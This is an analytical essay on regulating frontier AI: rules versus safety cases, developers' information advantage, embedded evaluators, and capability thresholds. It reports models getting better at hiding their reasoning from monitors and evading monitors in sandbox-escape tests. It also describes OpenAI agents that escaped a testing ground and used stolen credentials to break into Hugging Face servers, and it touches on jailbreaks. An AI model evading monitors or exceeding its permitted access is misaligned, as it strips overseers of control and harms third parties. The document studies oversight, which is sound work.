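In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

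Suppose a law from December 2024 required every developer to use a monitor to check its models' written reasoning. Developers could still comply fully and pass inspections, but the monitor would catch less each year because models would do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This failure is more worrying than that of the coding test, whose publisher announced that it no longer worked.

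Repealing the law would still be a mistake. The Institute also found that when it told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often evaded a monitor with access only to their actions than one that also had access to their reasoning, and it considers that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. A different rule, forbidding developers to penalise a model for alarming thoughts during training, might even have helped to preserve the method. It might also have failed, since a more capable model may need to write less down. But under a goal, a developer could let visible reasoning disappear as long as it had another argument for safety, and other developers might later regret the loss.

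A safety case from 2024 that relied on the model's written reasoning would have weakened for the same reason as the rule. But its author would at least have recorded the assumption that the model cannot do difficult work without writing it down, so a reviewer in 2026 could check whether that was still true. If it was no longer true and the developer had nothing to replace it with, the goal would still be clear, but the developer could not show that it had met it.

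### How much harm an outdated rule does

Governments can sometimes change technical rules quickly. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, and wait 30 days before the final version takes effect, but Winter and Bullock describe several exceptions. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded by selling modified chips there that complied with the limits. On 17 October 2023 the department announced a rule against the modified chips, and the rule took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to deal with any further redesign "the very next day".

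A determined agency can amend a rule quickly once it knows what is wrong, although Nvidia had time to sell the modified chips before the amendment. Frequent amendments do not help much if the rule measures the wrong thing, as the supercomputer controls show. A rule is also harder to change if a legislature has written the details into the statute.

An outdated rule seems to do more damage when complying with it is all a developer has to do. If a good SWE-bench Verified score entitled developers to release a model, the obsolete test could let a dangerous one through, whereas having to report the score along with much else would only waste a little time. Obsolescence is therefore a strong argument against using a list of measures instead of a goal, but a much weaker one against adding a few required measures to a goal.

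Even a minimum requirement can do harm if it stops people from doing something useful. Nevada's 2011 driverless car law defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Other rules stop applying. In 1992 Congress wrote detailed rules for digital audio tape recorders, which it expected to become common in homes, and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court later ruled that the law did not cover an early MP3 player.

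A law that sets a broad goal may not last either if legislators have not worked out what they want to prevent. The Sherman Act, the foundation of American competition law, has survived since 1890 with a broad ban on agreements in restraint of trade. But courts needed many decisions to establish what the ban covers, and a society worried about AI catastrophes may not want to learn the meaning of "acceptable risk" that way. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984 also used broad language, making it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this covered people who broke a website's terms of service, and prosecutors charged some of them before courts narrowed the law's scope.

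An AI safety objective is more precise than either of these laws if it specifies a level of harm and a probability. It can last because people will care about a thousand deaths whatever kind of model causes them. But the evidence that the probability is low enough will go out of date, and somebody has to notice when it does. If a developer never updates its safety case and the reviewer still applies the expectations of two years ago, a goal can fail in much the same way as an outdated rule.

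### Rules and safety cases compared

The table shows how Buhl and colleagues compare specific rules with safety cases, on six points, as ways of checking that a developer has obeyed the law.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Rules may lock in poor practices and be hard to update | Developers can choose the methods that suit each system |
| Innovation | Developers have little incentive to go beyond the rules | Developers can use new safety methods if they can justify them |
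| Legal certainty | Usually higher | Usually lower |
| Consistency | Regulators apply the same objective test to everyone | Much depends on the regulator's judgement |
| Transparency | Usually public, fairly short and clear-cut | Often long and technical, and perhaps partly secret |
| Cost to the regulator | Cheap to check, but expensive to write and keep up to date | Expensive to review one by one, but perhaps cheaper to set up |

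Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases over fixed rules for frontier AI, though they consider neither approach better in general. Their reasons are that the systems change fast, serve many purposes and lack a standard design, and that the few developers concerned know more than regulators and can afford the work. These conditions could change, and a regulator that had to deal with hundreds of developers of similar systems would have good reason to prefer rules.

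A developer that can choose its own methods has a reason to look for better safeguards, but also for easier ways to persuade a reviewer. Which it does depends on how good the reviewer is. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether rules or safety cases are easier to cheat. Companies can exploit loopholes in rules, and Schuett and colleagues give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. But a weak safety case can get past a reviewer who makes a subjective judgement. Lobbyists may find it easier to influence the writing of a rule, while a regulator who decides case by case has more room to do favours.

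One advantage of rules is that people know what is required of them. Winter and Bullock use the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but drivers can follow the limit, and police can enforce it, far more easily than an instruction to drive safely. The public can also see when the limit no longer makes sense. If a regulator's private idea of a good safety case goes out of date, outsiders may not find out for years.

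Some duties for AI developers are already clear enough to write as rules. Schuett and colleagues think that governments know fairly well what information to request about a model, and that companies have reasons to withhold it, so a law should say exactly what they must disclose. For ordinary software flaws, a rule could borrow from existing schemes that protect outsiders who report a flaw and let them publish it after a set number of days. Neither rule depends on knowing how to make a powerful model safe, so developers would find it hard to argue that progress in AI had made it unreasonable to, for example, respond to a security researcher.

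### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues don't choose between goals and rules for a whole law. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum and choose a place on it for each requirement, with four questions that limit how specific it should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How well do the companies' incentives match the public interest?

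Poor understanding of a risk, or of how to reduce it, is a reason to prefer a broad requirement, while a strong need for certainty is usually a reason to prefer a specific one. A company whose incentives lead it to care too little about safety may interpret a broad goal in its own favour, or do the minimum a detailed rule requires and look for gaps in it. Schuett and colleagues say they do not know which is worse, and conclude that someone must supervise the company closely in either case.

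They then ask whether the legislature, the regulator or a voluntary standards body should fill in the details. It should be whichever body has the expertise, can update the requirement fairly easily and has incentives close to the public's. A higher body should delegate the work only if it can oversee the result. The choice affects how soon requirements go out of date, because the legislature is usually the slowest to change them. Standards bodies can be slow too, especially when many interested parties have to agree.

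Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They would keep requirements broad for company safety frameworks, tests for dangerous abilities, safety research, preventing misuse and controlling training data. They place security in the middle, because government experts know a lot about protecting secrets but less about attacks unique to AI. They think requirements could be rather specific for disclosure, reports of software flaws and marking AI-generated material, since other fields already have standards to adapt, though they concede that people can still tamper with watermarks. They are very uncertain about exactly where many of these practices belong.

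They advise governments to begin with broad principles and a few rules, watch developers closely and quickly build up expert staff. Developers might have to submit a safety case before each release, and some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. The law should contain more rules as good practices emerge and regulators learn more.

This plan assumes that regulators can judge a safety practice before they can prescribe one. That is plausible, since METR could see that a survey of 16 employees did not show what Anthropic wanted it to show, without having a perfect way to measure the automation of research. But METR specializes in testing models, and a new regulator might not have spotted the problem. If regulators cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, the case for starting with principles is much weaker. Schuett and colleagues accept that a government that rejects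 their assumptions might prefer more rules.

American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. It began with specific rules, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and which companies still found burdensome. Regulators began moving towards principles in the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues explain that AI regulation should start with principles because AI regulators know less than the industry, whereas the first nuclear regulators knew more because the military had developed the technology.

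The right time to move towards rules is less clear. Schuett and colleagues expect the move to come after good practices emerge, but visible reasoning looked like one of the better safety methods in 2024 and was losing its reliability by the end of 2026. If the methods that work on each generation of models become unreliable on the next, regulators may never have settled rules for the most capable systems, though they could still have them for older and weaker ones.

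### Turning good safety cases into standards

Buhl and colleagues would base the rules for older systems on past safety cases. Clymer and colleagues go further and want hard standards wherever possible, because clear requirements are more objective and make it easier to hold companies to account.

One example comes from aviation, where a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, with a specified reliability. Another is Anthropic's policy of securing a model's weights once the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. One rationale for this policy is that a system is probably safe if it cannot copy itself without help, or if its developer has secured the weights and adequately monitors what the system does on the company's servers.

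Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, whereas safety cases are meant to change. This objection doesn't fit the aviation example well, because that standard sets a level of performance and lets the manufacturer choose the equipment. It is a smaller, more precise goal rather than a prescriptive rule. Feakins and colleagues recommend something similar themselves, since they want frontier AI to have equivalents, for particular hazards, of the safety integrity levels that an international standard defines for the car industry. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what "standard" means.

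The objection that fixed requirements go out of date is much stronger when a standard specifies which safeguard to use. Suppose that sending risky requests to a weaker model works well for Claude Fable 5, and a regulator makes this compulsory for every model with the same hacking ability. A developer that later invents a better safeguard would have to either keep the old one as well or ask for an exemption.

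Limiting such rules to systems behind the frontier, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, only partly solves the problem, because a model's danger depends on more than its ability. In 2028, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview might be less dangerous than the original if organisations had fixed the flaws it could exploit, or more dangerous if thousands of criminals could run a copy. A safeguard that was sufficient in 2026 might then be unnecessary or far too weak.

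Clymer and colleagues sensibly propose stating the connection between each hard standard and the safety argument behind it. If a regulator requires developers to monitor written reasoning, it should record its reason, which is that models cannot do difficult work without writing it down. Evidence like the UK AI Security Institute's would then give anyone a specific reason to ask for a change. Winter and Bullock similarly recommend that laws state their purpose and that agencies regularly check whether a rule still serves it. They also warn that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality.

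## Why developers, who know most, should have to make the argument

Somebody has to notice when the reason for a rule no longer holds. If a new model starts doing difficult work without writing out its reasoning, the developer's staff will probably find out months before any official does. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning one party to a decision knows much more than the other about the relevant facts. Proponents of safety cases think this asymmetry is a good reason to make the developer show that a system is safe, rather than make a regulator show that it is dangerous.

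### What the developer knows

A developer knows what text it trained its model on and which behaviour it rewarded. It has unpublished test results, often for early versions that nobody outside the company has used. It knows which safeguards failed and how long staff took to respond. It also knows its plans, such as how much larger the next training run will be and which internal jobs the model will do first.

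In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Outsiders had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

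Developers can easily share some of this knowledge through documents, written answers and interviews, like those behind METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. A regulator with the right legal powers could demand all three. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people haven't written it down and might struggle to if asked. An engineer who has watched dozens of training runs may feel that a score is suspiciously good long before they can say why. Buhl and colleagues think some tacit knowledge would be hard to convey even if the law required developers to share information.

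Developers' tacit knowledge seems to be a better reason for making them write the argument than their access to documents. A regulator could collect every document and do its own analysis, but it might still not know which test results the people who produced them privately distrust.

Sometimes the government knows more than the developer. It may know secret methods of attack, or which groups are trying to make a biological weapon, and a developer cannot fairly carry the burden of proof on facts the government refuses to share. For those parts of a safety case, the government would have to share what it knows or do the assessment itself.

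### Why the burden should fall on the developer

The proponents' argument runs roughly as follows:

- The developer can find out more cheaply than anyone else whether its system is dangerous.
- It is therefore efficient to make the developer do the work of showing that the system is safe.
- If the developer cannot release the system until it has done so, it has a reason to look for evidence that it might otherwise avoid.
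- The regulator then has to check an answer instead of producing one, which takes less knowledge.

Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases are more efficient than specific rules, which require the regulator to work out which safety practices are adequate even though it has less information, money and expertise than the companies. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to narrow the gap, but Buhl and colleagues think developers probably still have a significant advantage. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a similar division of labour in California's frontier AI law, under which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify what they say.

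The last step in the argument is the weakest, because an answer is easy to check only if it is precise. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to act more like scientists by forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence, instead of testing the claims in a developer's safety case.

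A proponent can answer that when the developer has the burden of proof, a claim too vague to check fails, so the developer has a reason to make it more precise. This deals with deliberate vagueness but not with Cotra's other point, since a reviewer who sends back a vague claim may not be able to tell the developer what a good one would look like. A regulator probably needs some investigators of its own as well as people who read safety cases.

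Regulators would also need to stay competent. Buhl and colleagues warn that regulators who don't have to specify safety practices may rely more on the industry for information and develop less expertise themselves. After ten years of only reading developers' arguments, an agency might be unable to recognise a bad one. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators could begin by requiring developers to submit safety cases, without the power to restrict releases. They could then practise reviewing, and add enforcement powers if there is evidence that future models are seriously dangerous.

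### A numerical example

Suppose a new model will earn its developer $500 million, and there is a 20% chance it has a dangerous flaw. A thorough test costs $10 million and always finds the flaw if there is one. Repairing the flaw costs another $150 million, including the cost of the delay. The developer cares only about money, and an undetected flaw would cost it nothing.

If the developer runs the test, it can expect to earn 500 − 10 − (0.2 × 150) = $460 million. The table compares this with what it earns if it doesn't test.

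| Who has the burden of proof | Developer does not test | Developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator must show danger | $500 million | $460 million |
| The developer must show safety | $0 | $460 million |

When the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, the developer does better by not testing it. Without a test, no one has evidence of danger that could stop the release, and the developer saves $40 million on average. If the developer instead has to show that the model is safe, it cannot release the model without the test, so the same test is worth $460 million to it.

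Real companies do lose money when their products cause harm. If an undetected flaw would cost this developer an average of D in lawsuits and lost customers, it would test without any legal duty if 0.2 × D were more than $40 million, which means D would have to be more than $200 million. Many ordinary flaws could be that expensive. But a catastrophe may do far more damage than the company could ever pay for, and nobody can trace some harms to a particular model. In these cases a developer could save money by skipping a test that everyone else would want it to run.

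Now suppose the developer in the example can also choose an easy test, which costs $1 million and finds the flaw only a quarter of the time. That test would find a flaw in 5% of cases instead of 20%. If the reviewer accepts either test, the developer can expect $491.5 million from the easy one, so it chooses that. The burden of proof has led the developer to produce evidence, but without a reason to choose the better test.

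If a developer caught using the easy test can never release the model, a 6.3% chance of being caught is enough to make the thorough test the better choice. If the reviewer only sends the case back, and the developer then has to run the thorough test and loses $50 million through delay, the chance of being caught has to be above 38%. A regulator that is reluctant to refuse permission therefore has to be much better at spotting weak evidence.

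### When the party that knows most leaves things out

The developer should write the argument because it knows the most about its system, but this knowledge also makes it best able to mislead. It knows which results to leave out, and reviewers can hardly ask about a test they don't know about.

Selective reporting can badly mislead a reviewer even if every reported result is true. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one safety test by luck, a developer that runs five independent tests has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to put in its safety case. A reviewer who sees only that pass would think the evidence is much stronger than it is. One remedy is for developers to register each test with the regulator before running it, so that the regulator can see if a result is missing.

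*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a milder example from Anthropic. In August 2026, the company's public risk report said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

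The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so calling it a lie would be unfair. But readers would not have learned how close the company thought it was to the figure it had denied reaching, or how unsure it was. A safety case could easily contain dozens of similar statements.

### Remedies for selective disclosure

Supporters of outside oversight have several remedies for different kinds of omission. Reviewers with access to the model can run a test the developer avoided, but the model's answers may not reveal how the developer trained it. Reviewers with the power to demand data can check the training records if they know what to ask for. METR discovered a mistake about Anthropic's training because it already suspected where the weak point was and asked for details.

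Penalties for false statements would deter outright lies, but they would do much less to deter sentences like "not yet by a factor of 2", which a company can defend in court. A regulator could make penalties more useful by requiring a senior employee to sign a statement that the safety case includes every result the company knows of that would weaken its claims. Leaving out such a result would then make the statement false.

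Staff can tell reviewers what to ask for, and only they have some of the tacit knowledge. They need protection because their employer can dismiss them for talking to reviewers. Independent reviewers have to combine all this information, and the developer must not have chosen them for being friendly.

By late 2026, model access had improved considerably, although no law required it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The arrangements that followed in the autumn went further in some ways, but they also showed the limits of review that depends on a company's agreement. Penalties for misleading the public and legal protection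 for staff require legislation, because no private agreement can supply them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Evaluators who work inside a company in this way, called embedded assessors, could pick up some of the tacit knowledge that a document request misses, because they hear what employees are worried about.

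Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess. According to Dmytro Sizov, writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), the six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic also gave up the right to veto METR's reports, which it had kept for the reviews earlier in the year.

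OpenAI announced its version, involving four organisations, a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, would analyse training runs mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research would investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, would review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. The table compares the agreements whose terms are clearest.

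| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
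| What the company can remove | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | METR may criticise the redactions but not reveal what they cover | OpenAI must formally confirm what staff said, or Apollo must establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

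*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but may publish results only for released models. The public will therefore learn nothing from the assessment about unreleased models, where the developer's information advantage is greatest. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce did negotiate some useful protections. It can ask for more access. OpenAI decides whether to agree, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. It is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, so people with authority over the company will at least see findings that the public cannot. Apollo Research has similar rights,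 and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain its own limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee told Apollo, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds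 Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organisations are good choices and is glad that OpenAI acted when nobody was forcing it to, but finds that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That judgement seems fair, and it suggests how far a company can scale back a voluntary promise in two months.

Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more access but has the same basic weakness. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

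The point about authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place in large banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, cannot remove its supervisors. The point about independence is less simple, because most people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have worked or trained alongside the people who build them. A strict rule on social ties might leave a regulator with independent reviewers who are easy to fool because they lack expertise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

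METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an early idea of what the public gets from this kind of access. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than it had announced for the embedded team. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

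Anthropic has a respectable reason for withholding evidence, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research could be dangerous. But Cotra argues that outsiders should have to trust only evaluators' honesty, not their judgement on difficult scientific questions. This assessment falls well short of that standard, because readers mostly can't check METR's reasoning. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to hire overly friendly ones.

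A regulator could solve part of the problem. Anthropic was worried about competitors, and a government reviewer with a duty of confidentiality is not a competitor. The law could let developers omit from the public version of a safety case some details that they must give the regulator. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but developers would no longer decide how much evidence the regulator could see.

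### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper said they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident.

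On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. ABC News gives more of their account. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the incident. He said that talking to METR was part of the job and that OpenAI had given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

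OpenAI responded the next day, saying an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain publicly what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and safety researchers can break reasonable confidentiality rules like anyone else. OpenAI may also have used such a rule against people who had become inconvenient. The letter's other concern applies either way. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. An employee who has seen three people lose their jobs, and does not know exactly what they did wrong, will probably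 tell an outside evaluator less.

OpenAI's November terms make the boundary clearer, but they may discourage the most useful conversations. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. Someone who wants to report that a manager hid a test result is unlikely to accept that condition.

If safety cases are to depend on what developers know, a law would have to let staff speak to the official reviewer without their employer's permission or knowledge. It could still forbid them to give the same information to a newspaper or a competitor. This would protect most of the company's legitimate secrets and give employees a clear rule about whom they can talk to. It would make disputes like the one at OpenAI less likely when the reviewer is a regulator, though it would not have settled that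 dispute by itself, since OpenAI had invited METR, which had no official status.

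## Using safety cases to justify capability thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks already contain part of the argument that proponents of safety cases want from them. The frameworks consist largely of promises that if a model reaches a stated dangerous ability, the company will have stated safeguards in place before going further. The stated level of ability is called a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's list of the elements that twelve companies' policies share, puts capability thresholds first. A company can make such a promise before it knows when a dangerous model will arrive, and the promise requires little of the company while its models are harmless.

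Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy matched levels of ability with safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to Buhl and colleagues, 16 companies committed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publishing frameworks before the international AI summit of February 2025.

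### What an if-then promise takes for granted

An if-then promise protects people only if the threshold is low enough, the company notices when a model crosses it, and the safeguards work. Companies have often said that these conditions hold without arguing for it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later the company downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation of the stronger safeguards but would no longer trigger them automatically. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities needed the stronger safeguards. Anthropic may well be right, but a threshold chosen for lack of a better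 one could just as easily have been too high, and then nobody would have had a reason to act until it was too late.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. If a threshold is too high, the company could release a dangerous model while following its framework.

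Companies can also fail to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This is a serious weakness of any safeguard triggered by a model's capabilities, because a company that underestimates the model will not turn the safeguard on.

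Anthropic had admitted to smaller problems in October 2024, after a year under its first policy. That policy required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scaling-up of a model, but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and it found that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some tests also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic (2026) says in its record of policy updates that these lapses posed minimal risk. The 2024 models were probably too weak for the lapses to matter, but the same lapses would matter much more for a model close to a threshold.

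Finally, a company can install every safeguard it promised and still fail to stop an attacker. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 framework, argues that the sections on safeguards mostly give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". A company that promises only to have a filter keeps its promise even if the filter stops just one attacker in ten.

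### What a safety case adds

Buhl and colleagues see three ways a developer can use a safety case with its framework. First, it can record that it has followed the framework for a particular system. Second, it can promise an outcome in the framework, such as safeguards good enough to prevent unacceptable risk, and use the safety case to show that it has achieved that outcome. This helps when the developer does not understand its future models well enough to specify their safeguards now. Third, it can justify the framework itself by explaining why a system below the thresholds is safe enough to release as planned.

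Justifying the framework seems the most valuable of these. A developer that only records its compliance can produce a perfect record of following a bad threshold. Buhl and colleagues accept that a good framework should already contain its justification, and describe a safety case as a helpful prompt for writing one. The prompt would be useful because readers who see a threshold in a table may mistake it for a technical fact and forget that somebody had to decide how much risk to allow.

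Hilton and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that safety cases can support the commitments AI companies made in Seoul and help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

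Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain the reasoning most clearly in the Institute's related article. A company writes its framework partly for systems that do not exist yet, so someone still has to work out whether a particular model, with its safeguards, meets the framework's conditions. In one of their examples, a developer writes a safety case to check that its next system will meet its framework, then sends the safety case to an outside group to look for faults.

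This is a good argument for using safety cases to keep the Seoul commitments, though it does not show that they are the only way to do so. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to specify the top claim of a frontier AI safety case, and the Seoul commitments do not specify it either, since companies set their own thresholds. A company could therefore write an excellent safety case for meeting a threshold that allows far too much risk.

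### A biological weapons threshold worked through

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Simplified into an if-then promise, it might read as follows:

> If a model can significantly help such people make and use a biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, the developer will have safeguards that stop users from getting this help and that protect the model from theft.

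A safety case would first have to justify setting the threshold at "significantly help". Suppose the objective is that the model adds no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack. Suppose also that 50 people with this background attempt one each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model. The model meets the objective if it raises each person's chance by no more than 1 in 50,000, to 3 in 100,000. If 500 people try, the permitted increase per person is one-tenth as large.

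These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. But the example shows that nobody can judge how much help is too much without some idea of how many people would use it. The developer could support its estimate with the history of attempted attacks and the judgement of biologists and intelligence officials. A reviewer could then dispute that estimate, which is much more specific than the phrase "significantly help".

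The comparison also needs a fixed starting point, because a company that compared each model with the previous one could increase the danger a little every year without ever crossing the threshold. DeepMind measures the increase in risk against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. For its separate threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The safety case would need to justify the starting point too, since a later one leaves out the help that earlier models already gave.

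Next, the developer has to show that it would notice if its model crossed the threshold. It might recruit 30 biology graduates, give them the model, and ask them to complete harmless tasks that require the same skills as an attack. If none of them completed the whole sequence, the true success rate could still be almost 10% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which is over 3,000 times the 3 in 100,000 that the objective allows. No trial of a practical size could directly show that the rate is that low.

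The developer therefore needs an argument about how an attack works. The developer could divide the attack into stages and claim that the model gives no useful help with at least one stage that every attacker must complete. The evidence would be tests of the model on that stage and a report from specialists on why nobody can avoid it. A biologist who knows a way around the stage could defeat the argument, as could a red team that gets much better results after training the model on laboratory records.

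OpenAI has a sensible policy for cases where such an argument fails. It treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The developer then has to make a safeguards argument.

If the model raised each attacker's chance of success to 1 in 1,000 and all 50 could use it freely, it would add almost 1 in 20 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. If only one attacker could get its help, it would add about 1 in 1,000, the most the objective allows, so the safeguards would have to stop the other 49 from getting its help.

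A filter that blocks 98% of dangerous requests is not enough, because an attacker can rephrase a request a hundred times, and once somebody posts a working jailbreak, other attackers can use it too. Anthropic's policy therefore calls for a strong case that users cannot "reliably, sustainably" get round the measures. Good evidence would include the results of long attacks by skilled red-teamers and records of how quickly staff found and fixed earlier jailbreaks.

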